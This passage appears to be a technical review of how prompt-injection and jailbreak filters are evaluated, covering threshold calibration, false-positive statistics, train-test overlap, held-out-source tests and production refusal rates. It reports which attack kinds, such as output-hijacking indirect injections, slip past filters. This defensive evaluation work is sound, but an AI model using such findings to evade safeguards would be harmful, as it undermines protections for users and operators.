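An operator has to choose a threshold before the traffic arrives, so a realistic test should also set the threshold first. The tester divides the benign prompts into a calibration set and a test set, keeping prompts from the same seed family together, and runs the filter on the calibration set. With 10,000 calibration prompts and a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, ten prompts may score above the threshold, so the tester sets it at the eleventh-highest score. With the threshold fixed, the tester runs the filter on the benign test prompts and the attacks, and reports the false-positive rate and the catch rate. The measured false-positive rate will rarely be exactly 0.1%, so the report should give it as well as the target.

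The calibration set has to be large because the threshold depends on only a few of its highest scores. If the 10,000 prompts are independent and resemble future traffic, the true false-positive rate will probably be between about 0.05% and 0.18%. With 1,000 prompts, only one can score above the threshold, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.56%.

Jacob and colleagues chose their thresholds using the test data, which an operator could not do. They write that they should have used their validation set, but it would have been too small. It had about 1,000 prompts, roughly half of them benign, so flagging even one benign prompt would have meant a false-positive rate of about 0.2%.

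In another experiment, they set a threshold at 0.05% false positives on application requests and then used the same threshold on chats. The filter flagged 0.06% of the chats, close to the target. A version trained without chats flagged 0.32%, more than six times the target, although both versions had the same false-positive rate on the application requests.

### Gate AI and a single threshold for 16 benchmarks

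Some developers choose a new threshold for each benchmark, which an operator with mixed traffic could not do. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, instead applied one threshold to 16 public benchmarks containing 12,111 prompts. They were evaluating their own product, Gate, and keep its inner workings secret.

Goehausen and Sousa used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the prompts into five parts and scoring each part with a version of the filter trained on the other four. They then looked for the threshold with the highest F1 among those with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. They also report results at 0.5, the threshold with the highest F1 overall.

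| Threshold | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 with at most 1% false positives | 95.4% | 1.0% | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| 0.5 | 98.9% | 4.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |

F1 is higher at the second threshold, even though that threshold blocks about four times as many benign prompts, because most of the prompts in this corpus are attacks. A filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of 84.4%, which implies that about 73% of the prompts are attacks. With one attack per 1,000 requests, precision would fall from 99.6% to 8.7% at the first threshold and from 98.5% to 2.3% at the second.

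Using a single threshold also shows differences between benchmarks that tuning the threshold for each one would partly hide. At the threshold where Gate blocked 1.0% of benign prompts overall, it blocked 2.7% of those in NotInject and 1.4% of those in WildGuard. Its F1 ranged from 99.7% on one set of attempts to steal system prompts to 74.6% on ILION-Bench, which has an unusual role-playing structure.

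Goehausen and Sousa contradict themselves about which data they used to choose the main threshold. In one passage they write that they chose it without seeing the prompts they then scored the filter on, but their account of the method and their results section both describe a search over the held-out predictions, the same ones they scored. If they did search those predictions, this probably inflates the catch rate very little, because they chose only one threshold and had more than 3,000 benign prompts. But the 1.0% false-positive rate is then a limit they imposed on the data, and they have not tested whether it holds on new prompts.

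Published catch rates come with different false-positive rates, so a filter can appear better because it flags more. To compare Gate with other filters, Goehausen and Sousa adjusted Gate's threshold to match each competitor's false-positive rate on a benchmark, where that rate was available. On the deepset collection, for example, Lakera Guard had an F1 of 82.3% with a false-positive rate of 0.7%, and Gate had an F1 of 88.7% at the same rate.

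This is fairer than comparing filters at different rates, but it gives Gate an advantage. The competitor used a preset threshold, while Goehausen and Sousa set Gate's threshold using the same prompts they then scored it on. They acknowledge this "double-dipping" and say that it slightly overstates Gate's F1.

The effect can be large on a small benchmark. BIPIA, a collection of indirect injections, contributed only 125 prompts. At the global threshold, Gate's F1 was 80.2%, compared with 88.0% for the best competitor. When Goehausen and Sousa set Gate's threshold to match that competitor's false-positive rate of zero, Gate's F1 rose to 91.9%, the highest score. Some of the 11.7-point gain is real, since the global threshold may have been too strict for these prompts, but an operator would not have known the better threshold in advance.

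The choice of comparisons also helps Gate. For competitors other than Lakera, the main results table includes a matched comparison only when re-tuning improved Gate's score. Lakera appears on seven benchmarks, but the false-positive rates match on only two, and one of those matches is at 29.5%, a rate few operators would accept. On three others, Lakera's rate was unknown, and Goehausen and Sousa assumed 1% for Gate. The last two contain only benign prompts, so the false-positive rate is itself the result and can't be matched.

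### Thresholds carried over to documents

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested ProtectAI v2 and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each filter's threshold to flag 1% of 399 benign prompts from deepset (four prompts), then kept it fixed while running the filter on collections with other kinds of text.

The indirect injections came from BIPIA. Each was an email or a table with one instruction added at the end. Sixty of the instructions inserted a scam or misinformation. The other 150, which Biswas calls hijacks, changed the form of the model's output, for example by making it answer in another language. The figures below are percentages, except for the thresholds.

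| | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.028 | 0.004 | 0.021 |
| Direct injections missed | 54.8 | 53.2 | 83.7 |
| Jailbreaks missed | 13.6 | 1.0 | 8.3 |
| Harmful indirect injections missed | 65.0 | 21.7 | 90.0 |
| Hijack injections missed | 69.3 | 69.3 | 96.7 |
| Benign deepset prompts flagged | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Benign documents flagged | 39.7 | 14.5 | 2.7 |
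| NotInject prompts flagged | 46.0 | 19.2 | 13.0 |

The false-positive rate was 1% only on the prompts that Biswas had used to set it. On documents, ProtectAI v2 flagged 39.7% of the benign ones but only 30.7% of those with a hijack injection, which is worse than random guessing. Prompt Guard 2 (86M) caught fewer than half of the direct injections at a 1% false-positive rate, while Meta measured a catch rate of 97.5% at the same false-positive rate. The two tests used different attacks and different benign prompts, and a catch rate "at 1% false positives" is hard to interpret unless the tester says which prompts the 1% refers to.

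When Biswas set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of the benign documents, the classifiers still missed between 96% and 100% of the hijacks. Their scores for hijacked and benign documents overlap too much for a new threshold to help, so they need different training. A fourth filter, a general-purpose language model acting as a judge, missed 80.5% of the hijacks at its original threshold but flagged only about 0.1% of the benign documents. Its AUC was 0.91, and its scores separated most attacks from benign documents, so it could have caught more attacks with a threshold chosen for documents.

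*PIShield* (2025) reports that several filters also had extremely high false-positive rates on long benign passages, while PIShield, the filter it proposes, had a low rate.

Biswas's main concern is how confident the filters were when they missed an attack. The study measures this as severity, the average of $1 - p$ over the missed attacks, where $p$ is the filter's probability that the text is an attack. A severity near 1 means the filter rated its missed attacks as almost certainly safe. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were at least ten misses.

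Much of this follows from the thresholds. With a threshold of 0.004, every missed attack scores below 0.004, so severity must be above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the average score of the missed attacks was about 0.001 to 0.007, well below the thresholds in most cases. An application that sent doubtful texts to a human reviewer would therefore not have sent these, unless it treated scores well under 1% as doubtful.

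Calibration error, the standard check on a filter's confidence, can miss this problem. It compares the filter's scores with how often texts at each score turn out to be attacks. For Prompt Guard 2 (86M) on the harmful indirect injections, the error was only 0.062, but benign documents dominated that result because they outnumbered attacks 778 to 60. When Biswas calculated the error on the attacks alone, it was 0.907. This shows that the filter gave most of these attacks very low scores, but it isn't a fair test of calibration by itself, because even a perfectly calibrated filter can have a large error on attacks alone. If a third of a group of ambiguous texts were attacks, such a filter would give every text a score of one third, and its error on the attacks would be 0.67.

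Many of the missed attacks worked. Biswas ran the indirect injections on Qwen2.5-7B, a small freely available model with no other defence, and 41% succeeded. ProtectAI v2 had missed 64% of the successful attacks, Prompt Guard 2 (86M) 60%, and the 22M version 97%. The study found no sign that the filters caught successful attacks more often than failed ones.

Each of the seven categories has only 30 prompts, a small sample for conclusions about particular types of attack. Prompt Guard 2 (86M) missed 16 of the 30 injections that asked for emoji in place of words, and the 95% Wilson interval for that miss rate runs from 36% to 70%. The true uncertainty is larger because the prompts in a category are so alike. All the indirect injections come from one source, BIPIA. The general finding that all three classifiers miss most hijacks is much better supported than any ranking of the categories.

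### The cost of proving a low rate

A filter that flags none of the benign prompts in a test may still flag some in use. If its true false-positive rate is $f$, the chance that it flags none of $n$ independent prompts is $(1-f)^n$. The highest rate that remains plausible at the 95% confidence level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

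By the statistical rule of three, zero false positives on NotInject's 339 prompts shows only that the false-positive rate on such prompts is probably below 0.9%. ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard blocked none of them, but each could still block one in 120 such prompts. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms. A claim of below 0.01% needs about 30,000.

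These are minimum numbers, because one false alarm raises the bound from 3/$n$ to about 4.7/$n$. Suppose a filter's true false-positive rate is 0.05%, half the 0.1% target. In a test with 3,000 prompts, it would raise 1.5 false alarms on average and have only a 22% chance of raising none, which it would need to do to pass. With 20,000 prompts, the tester could accept up to 12 false alarms, and the same filter would pass about 79% of the time.

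The rule also assumes independent prompts, so 3,000 variations on 100 templates would not be enough. Writing thousands of distinct benign prompts by hand is expensive, and most public sets of hard-benign prompts are far too small. Real traffic is the obvious source for samples this large.

### False positives on production traffic

Anthropic has published measurements on the traffic of its own chatbot, Claude. Its Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Unlike most filters described so far, they screen the model's output as well as the user's input. They target one narrow danger, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

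Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested classifiers that guard a model against chemical weapons requests. With the classifiers, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts held out from training, compared with 14% without them. On production traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

The same paper reports that outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break an earlier prototype, which refused far more requests than the later version. The 0.38% is for the later version, so it would be wrong to quote it with the testers' result as one operating point.

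Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They set most of their classifiers' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In the final system, a linear probe on the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores every exchange. If its score is high enough, a separate classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to this classifier. Because a high probe score leads only to a second check, the probe's threshold can be much lower than if it blocked requests directly.

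From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores live traffic but its verdicts don't affect what users see. The system flagged 0.05% of requests. They also report production refusal rates for three other systems, along with the number of serious weaknesses that hired testers found per million attempts.

| System | Production requests refused | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
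|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads input and output together | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Final system with probe | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, a reduction of almost 90%. Compared with the 0.073% for their own version of the previous generation, the reduction is about a third. Two of the other systems refused fewer requests than the final one. The final system's main advantages are that it uses less than a tenth of the compute of any other system in the table except the two-classifier sequence, and that it has a lower rate of weaknesses. That rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

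Production traffic has no labels, so 0.05% is the share of all requests that the system flagged, whether rightly or wrongly. If attacks are rare, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, even if every flagged request was harmless. If the system catches 95% of attacks, at most about one request in 1,900 was an attack, because otherwise it would have flagged more than 0.05% of the traffic. To find out what share of the flags were correct, someone has to read a sample of the flagged requests.

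An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users get blocked. A user who sends 20 ordinary requests a day would be refused about once every 100 days at a rate of 0.05%, and once every five days at 1%. A chemistry student would probably be refused more often. Cunningham and colleagues set the probe and the separate classifiers to the same 0.1% rate on WildChat, but the probe, tested by itself, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

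## Prompts shared between training and test sets (2026)

A filter can score well because it was trained on the test prompts or because its developer had seen them. Gakh suspected this of LLM Guard's new classifier, and PromptShield had a similar advantage over older filters. Neither study measured how much this raised the scores, but several papers from 2026 try to measure it.

### What can overlap

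The narrowest form of overlap is an identical prompt in both the training and test sets, often because of a random split. If a corpus contains a prompt twice and the tester puts a random 80% of the corpus in the training set, a copy that lands in the test set has an 80% chance of having the other copy in the training set. A filter that had only memorised its training data would then classify the test copy correctly. Near-duplicates, which differ by a name or some punctuation, have much the same effect, and a search for exact copies misses them.

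The prompts in a seed family all derive from one original but may share little text. Harnesses such as garak produce these families by design, and a random split scatters each family across the training and test sets. If a family has five prompts and 80% of the data is used for training, a prompt in the test set has a 99.8% chance of having at least one other prompt from its family in the training set.

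Even unrelated prompts often have similar lengths, layouts and subjects if they come from the same source dataset, because the same people collected them in the same way. If one dataset contains only attacks and another only office emails, a classifier can get nearly every label right by telling the two datasets apart. This shortcut will also give it a high score on a test set drawn from the same two datasets.

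Some filters, such as Vigil and Rebuff, compare each text with stored examples. Developers may not think of these examples as training data, so they may leave them out when they check for prompts shared with the test set. But a test prompt that is also a stored example will match itself perfectly.

Overlap can also arise without a shared file, when a developer runs a scan, reads the attacks that got through, adds rules and repeats the process until the filter blocks them all. Suppose a harness makes 20 prompts from each of ten templates. A tester shows the developer eight templates and hides the other two. The first version of the rules catches every prompt from four of the eight visible templates and one of the two hidden ones. After each scan, the developer writes rules for two of the visible templates whose prompts got through.

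| Scan | Caught, eight visible templates | Caught, two unseen templates |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80 of 160 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Second | 120 of 160 (75%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Third | 160 of 160 (100%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

The new rules match only the wording of four more templates. If the developer had seen all ten templates, the final score would have been perfect. Two unseen templates are enough to expose the problem but far too few to measure the catch rate on new attacks, since catching one of two is compatible with a true rate from 9% to 91%. If the developer reads the unseen prompts that got through and writes another rule, the tester needs new templates.

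### A filter trained with garak

At least one released filter has material from a test harness in its training data. NVIDIA's *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect* describes a jailbreak filter that converts a text into an embedding, a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, and classifies the embedding with a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. According to the model card, NVIDIA's *nemoguard jailbreak detect*, the company trained the filter on three open datasets after removing duplicates and augmenting the jailbreak data "with the use of garak".

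Training on known attacks is sensible, but it makes a garak scan a poor test of this filter. Someone could easily run one anyway, because NVIDIA also maintains garak. Removing duplicates from the training data does not help, because it only removes copies within the training set. NVIDIA calls the filter the best known public model for detecting jailbreak attempts at the time of its release, but a high catch rate on garak's prompts would be weak support for that claim. A tester would need attacks from other sources, or new garak probes built on ideas that the old ones don't use.

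### Finding near-copies and keeping families together

The usual measure of shared text is Jaccard similarity. The tester cuts each text into overlapping pieces, called shingles, and divides the number of pieces that two texts share by the number of different pieces in both together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The requests "please translate this short letter into French today" and "please translate this short letter into German today" each contain seven pairs of neighbouring words. They share the five from "please translate" to "letter into", and each has two of its own, so their similarity $J$ is 5/9, or 0.56. Goehausen and Sousa use runs of five characters, which would give this pair 0.66, and treat texts as near-duplicates from about 0.8. Changing one word out of eight is thus enough to escape detection. In a 50-word prompt, the same change would leave a similarity of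 0.92 on word pairs.

Comparing every pair among 105,000 prompts would take about 5.5 billion comparisons, most of which MinHash avoids. A hash function turns each piece of a text into an arbitrary-looking number, and the tester keeps only the smallest number for each text. Each piece in the two texts combined is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the probability that the texts share a minimum is exactly $J$. With 100 different hash functions, the two translation requests would share about 56 minimums, give or take ten.

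The tester can then divide the 100 minimums into 20 bands of five and compare only texts that agree on an entire band. The chance that two texts do so is

$$1 - (1 - J^5)^{20},$$

which is above 99.9% for a similarity of 0.8 and about 5% for 0.3. Close copies almost always come up for comparison, and most unrelated pairs never do.

MinHash detects shared text, so it misses prompts with a shared origin when one is a translation, thorough paraphrase or encoded copy of the other. It can also give misleading scores when a generator puts prompts in wrappers. If a 60-character request appears once by itself and once after a 96-character wrapper, the similarity between the two, measured on runs of five characters, is 0.37. Two unrelated 60-character requests in the same wrapper would score 0.43. A cut-off low enough to link the request to its wrapped copy would therefore also link that copy to everything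 else in the same wrapper.

To split by seed family, the tester groups prompts with similar text and assigns each whole group to either the training set or the test set. If one prompt resembles a second and the second resembles a third, all three go in the same group. Where the generator recorded each prompt's origin, the tester can use those records instead of text similarity.

### Holding out a whole source

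A seed-family split still leaves prompts from the same dataset in both the training and test sets. In a held-out-source test, also called leave-one-dataset-out, the tester trains the filter on all datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin, who works at the AI-agent security company Zenity, ran this test on linear probes, which are classifiers that use a model's internal activations as input.

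Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and injections in emails, code, tables and tool output. The benign ones include emails from the energy company Enron and ordinary instructions to chatbots. Two of the password datasets use the same system prompt, so Fomin merged them, which left 17 sources to hold out. Six of these contain only attacks, five contain only benign prompts, and six contain both.

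For comparison, Fomin ran ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which mixes all the sources before dividing them. With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation but 0.912 on held-out sources. This means the probe put 88 in 1,000 attack–benign pairs in the wrong order on held-out sources, compared with 4 in 1,000 in cross-validation. The AUC was 0.997 on the official test splits that came with six of the datasets, so those splits did not reveal the drop either.

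| Model whose activations the probe reads | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on held-out sources | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The gaps are as Fomin reports them, though the last should probably be 16.9, judging by the two AUCs beside it. In cross-validation, the four probes score almost the same, with both Qwen models slightly ahead of Llama, but on new sources Llama is far ahead of both.

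The loss also varied a lot between datasets. The next table gives the Llama probe's accuracy, in percent, on the six datasets with official test splits.

| Dataset | Contents | Official test split | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attacks only | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Enron | Benign only | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| Jayavibhav | Both | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Qualifire | Both | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| SafeGuard | Both | 97.9 | 96.7 |
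| deepset | Both | 80.2 | 77.7 |

All the errors on Enron are false positives, so the false-positive rate on office email was 0.8% when the probe had trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when it hadn't. On Mosscap, a set of password-extraction attempts, the share of missed attacks rose from 0.5% to 20.6% without training on that dataset. The error rate on SafeGuard barely changed, perhaps because other datasets contain similar prompts. The two columns use different samples of each dataset, and deepset's official split has only 116 prompts, so its small gap means little.

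Two features of the study could exaggerate the gap. AUC requires both attacks and benign prompts, but 11 of the 17 sources have only one kind. Fomin therefore pooled the scores from 17 separately trained probes, and some attacks may rank below benign prompts only because one probe tends to give higher scores than another. Recognising the dataset also helps a probe more than usual when all of a dataset's prompts have the same label. However, there was still a weighted gap of 12.5 points on five datasets with a reasonable mix of attacks and benign prompts.

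### How recognisable the datasets are

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, which converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, each ideally representing one concept. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 89.1% using the raw activations that the main probe used and about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset.

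A probe could therefore use the identity of the dataset as a shortcut. To find out whether it did, Fomin compared each feature's weight in a probe trained on all the data with its weight after one dataset had gone:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the full probe and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$. The result, called retention, is near 1 for a feature that keeps its weight whichever dataset is removed. One feature that separated attacks from benign prompts well had a retention of 3%, because nearly all of its weight depended on Jayavibhav.

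Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) had a retention below 0.5 with Llama, and 44% did with Gemma. These shares depend on the cut-off. For Llama, the share would be 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. When Fomin removed the 14 features, the pooled AUC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

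Fomin then tried seven remedies, six on Llama and the last on Gemma. The table gives the change in the overall held-out-source result.

| Remedy | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, which discourages representations that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
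| Weighting by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing attacks and benign prompts | 0.0 |
| Removing the shortcut features | +0.7 |

None comes close to closing the gap. The second result is the most informative, because deleting 16 random directions lowered the score by only 0.02 points. The directions that identify a dataset evidently also help to identify attacks, which makes sense because a collection of email injections differs from a collection of emails partly in containing injections. Deleting the directions that identify a dataset raised accuracy on one set of email injections by 21.4 points and lowered it on a set of injections in tool output by 34.4 points.

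Fomin tuned these methods reasonably but not exhaustively, so better settings might help somewhat more. All seven reuse the same data, so none tests the more obvious remedy of adding prompts from more sources.

### Judge prompts, and the limits of the test

A language model acting as a judge needs no training set, so it might seem to avoid the problem of shared prompts. Fomin gave Llama 3.1 8B four instructions for judging 10,054 prompts from three indirect-injection datasets and three benign ones. The last row shows the probe's results on held-out sources.

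| Filter | Indirect injections caught (%) | Benign prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with basic instructions | 11.0 | 1.4 |
| Judge told about indirect injection | 23.5 | 0.5 |
| Judge given three examples | 46.0 | 3.5 |
| Judge told to act as a security analyst | 93.0 | 18.9 |
| Linear probe | 68.2 | 3.4 |

The wording of the judge's instructions changed the catch rate more than eightfold. The security-analyst version caught the most attacks, but it also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails from BIPIA. With a fifth version, which included an instruction to reason step by step, the judge never produced a readable verdict on the attacks. A developer who tries several versions and reports the best one has fitted the judge to the test, just as the developer in the ten-template example fitted the rules. Developers should choose the wording using a separate set of prompts. The experiment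 used only one small model, and a stronger judge might depend less on the wording of its instructions.

Fomin points out that a good result on held-out sources does not show that a filter can withstand an adaptive attacker. The result also depends on which datasets the tester collects. If two datasets are similar, as AdvBench and HarmBench (two sets of harmful requests) are, holding out one leaves the other in the training data. When Fomin held out whole categories of attack, which removed both from the training data at once, accuracy on these two datasets fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

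Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them benign, had exact copies in another dataset, so holding out one benign dataset could leave copies of some of its prompts in the training data. Removing these copies would probably widen the gap. The test requires one training run per source, which takes minutes for a logistic regression, but 17 rounds of fine-tuning a large model could be too expensive. It also requires control over the training data. Outsiders can't retrain a released filter, so they have to find out what it was trained on.

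### Copies in a 5,000-record corpus

In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) examined every decision that CASCADE, another of their filters, had made on 5,000 records. The Model Context Protocol is a standard way of connecting language models to tools. CASCADE combines keyword rules with a comparison against 565 stored examples, and can allow a request, block it or refer it to a person.

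In the main results for CASCADE, a request referred to a person counts as flagged, which gives a catch rate of 94.8% and a false-positive rate of 11.7%. CASCADE referred 68.5% of all requests in that run, so counting only blocked requests lowers the catch rate to 0.8% and the false-positive rate to 1.5%.

Of the 5,000 records, 1,351 (27%) were extra copies of other records. The table shows, in percent, the effect of removing these copies and other overlapping material.

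| Records used | Number | Catch rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,000 | 94.77 | 11.70 | 94.82 |
| One copy of each text | 3,649 | 94.63 | 12.20 | 94.69 |
| None that match a stored example | 4,391 | 94.94 | 9.94 | 95.47 |
| Distinct texts without wrappers | 1,255 | 85.84 | 21.13 | 84.87 |

Removing the surplus copies changed no figure by a full point. These copies were all inside the test corpus, and CASCADE nearly always gives identical texts the same verdict, so deleting a copy only reduces that text's weight in the average. The result shows that the copied texts were about as hard as the rest, but not whether copies affect the scores when one is in a training set and the other in the test set.

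Of the 561 distinct stored examples, 412 (73%) also appeared word for word in the test corpus, where they accounted for 609 records. Removing those records slightly raised the catch rate, but it also made the test easier, because nine in ten of them were texts without a wrapper, the hardest kind for CASCADE. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş concluded in an earlier version of the paper that the overlap had not inflated their results, but they have since corrected this. Among attacks without a wrapper, CASCADE caught 92.4% of the 303 that matched a stored example and 83.2% of the 642 that didn't.

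The nine-point difference may not be entirely due to storage, because the stored attacks could be easier to detect for other reasons. Storage didn't help with benign prompts, since CASCADE flagged 21.8% of those that matched a stored example and 19.0% of the others.

The wrappers had a larger effect. Two-thirds of the records consisted of another text inside one of five fixed wrappers that imitate tool calls and messages. Four contain attack wording and appear only around attacks, while the fifth is neutral and appears only around benign text. A rule that matches only those four wrappers would catch 72.8% of all attacks in the corpus with no false positives, whereas CASCADE's separate rule engine, with 93 patterns, caught 61.1%.

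Most texts appear both with and without a wrapper, so Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could compare the two. Wrapping cut the share of benign texts that CASCADE flagged from 21.2% to 3.2% and raised the share of attacks it caught from 86.0% to 98.0%. The wrapper alone reveals the label, as the dataset does in Fomin's study.

The copies did have one use, which was to reveal that CASCADE used different thresholds during a warm-up period that the filter's description did not mention. In 13 groups of identical texts, CASCADE had reached different decisions, and each time the decision that differed from the rest was among the first 48 requests. This inconsistency would not have shown up in a corpus without copies.

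The development records contain differing accounts of how the team chose CASCADE's thresholds, but in every account the data came from this corpus. Even the last row of the table is therefore not a result on unseen data.

### Jailbreaks unlike the training set

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, tested for familiarity differently. Their filter, HERALD, tracks how a model's activations change from layer to layer as it processes a prompt. They trained it on WildGuardMix and tested it on datasets including WildJailbreak, which draws on the same public chatbot conversations as WildGuardMix. After a reviewer raised this overlap, they selected 412 WildJailbreak prompts that share few word pairs with the training data and use attack strategies absent from it.

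The table gives F1 scores. The embedding and activation-difference classifiers are simpler filters that Mohammad and Bayazıt also trained on WildGuardMix. The last two entries are ready-made guard models.

| Filter | All of WildJailbreak | The 412 unlike the training set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HERALD (OLMo 2) | 98.4 | 95.7 | 2.7 |
| HERALD (Llama) | 95.8 | 93.1 | 2.7 |
| Embedding classifier (OLMo 2) | 94.2 | 90.1 | 4.1 |
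| Embedding classifier (Llama) | 79.4 | 75.9 | 3.5 |
| Activation difference (OLMo 2) | 91.0 | 87.3 | 3.7 |
| Activation difference (Llama) | 90.8 | 87.1 | 3.7 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 96.9 | 94.2 | 2.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96.4 | 94.8 | 1.6 |

Mohammad and Bayazıt describe these drops as 2 to 3 points, though they range from 1.6 to 4.1. They write that the two guard models had no overlap with WildGuardMix. If so, familiarity can't explain why those two also dropped, and the selected prompts must be somewhat harder for any filter. The six filters trained on WildGuardMix lost 3.4 points on average and the two guard models lost 2.2, so familiarity would explain only about one point. With 412 prompts, a difference that small could be due to chance alone.

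The paper concludes that HERALD's advantage on jailbreaks comes mainly from its method, not from familiar wording. The table supports this only in part. On the selected prompts, HERALD's OLMo 2 version leads Llama Guard 3 by 0.9 points, down from 2.0, and its Llama version trails both guards.

In another experiment, they trained HERALD on the Aegis collection instead of WildGuardMix. Its F1 on HarmBench fell by 9 to 13 points, depending on the model. HarmBench was a new source for both versions, so lost overlap doesn't explain the drop. The result shows how much a score on a new source can depend on the training collection.

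### Why removing copies is not enough

Overlap raises a score by an amount that depends on how many test prompts it affects and how much it helps with each. If $d$ is the affected share of the test set, $a$ the filter's accuracy on those prompts and $u$ the accuracy it would have had on them without the overlap, the score rises by

$$d(a-u).$$

Among CASCADE's attacks without wrappers, 32% matched a stored example, and their catch rate was 9.2 points higher than that of the rest. If storage caused all of that difference, it raised the overall catch rate for attacks without wrappers by about 3 points. Across the whole corpus, only 12% of records matched, so an effect of the same size would add about one point and be easy to miss.

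In ordinary cross-validation, by contrast, every test prompt comes from a dataset that the filter has trained on, so $d$ is 100% and a moderate benefit per prompt has a large effect on the total. A tester can therefore delete every duplicate and see hardly any change in the score, but the score can still drop by 20 points on a new source. Mohammad and Bayazıt's test lies between these cases. It removed familiar wording and strategies, but the 412 prompts still came from a collection related to the training data.

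Not all of Fomin's gap is due to overlap, however. A new dataset may contain a type of attack that no other dataset covers, and a drop on those prompts reflects a real weakness of the filter rather than an unfair advantage in the earlier test. Fomin also looked for copies only between datasets, so some of the high cross-validation score could come from near-copies within a single dataset. Repeating the cross-validation with seed families kept together would separate the effect of these near-copies from the effect of changing the source. If the score hardly fell, the change of source would account for most of the gap.

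### Frozen, private and fresh test sets

Grouping and held-out sources help a developer who controls the training data, but someone comparing finished filters needs a test set that none of the filters was trained on.

A frozen public split, such as the one in PIDS-Bench, fixes which prompts are for training and which are for testing. Everyone runs the same test, and outsiders can check the labels and look for duplicate prompts. The split is easy to use but most reliable when new, because nothing prevents developers from training on the test prompts, either deliberately or through another dataset that includes them. Goehausen and Sousa consider it almost certain that several popular injection datasets are already in the pretraining data of modern language models, which many filters are built on.

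A private test set keeps its prompts out of training data for longer than a public one. The best-known example for injection filters is Lakera's PINT. But Lakera also sells a filter, Lakera Guard, so it has a commercial interest in how filters rank on PINT. The results may still be right, but outsiders can't check a private set for mislabelled prompts, near-copies or a mix of attacks that favours one product. An independent organisation could hold the prompts instead, though someone would have to pay it to maintain them.

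A private test set also becomes less reliable as developers submit more versions of a filter. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions, all with a true catch rate of 90%, on a private set of 1,000 independent attacks. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 91.8% on average, through luck alone. Versions of one filter tend to make the same errors, which reduces the effect, but limiting submissions is still sensible. It is also sensible to report only the total score, because a developer with a list of missed prompts could write a rule for each.

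Freshly generated prompts can postdate a filter's training but may still reuse old attacks. In the ten-template example, new payloads in the eight visible templates would still give a catch rate of 100%. Someone has to invent new templates, check that the attacks work and write matching benign prompts. This option therefore takes the most work per prompt, so samples are usually small. If a filter catches the attacks from 18 of 20 new templates, the underlying rate could be anywhere from 70% to 97%. Scores from different rounds are comparable only if the tester reruns every filter on each new set.

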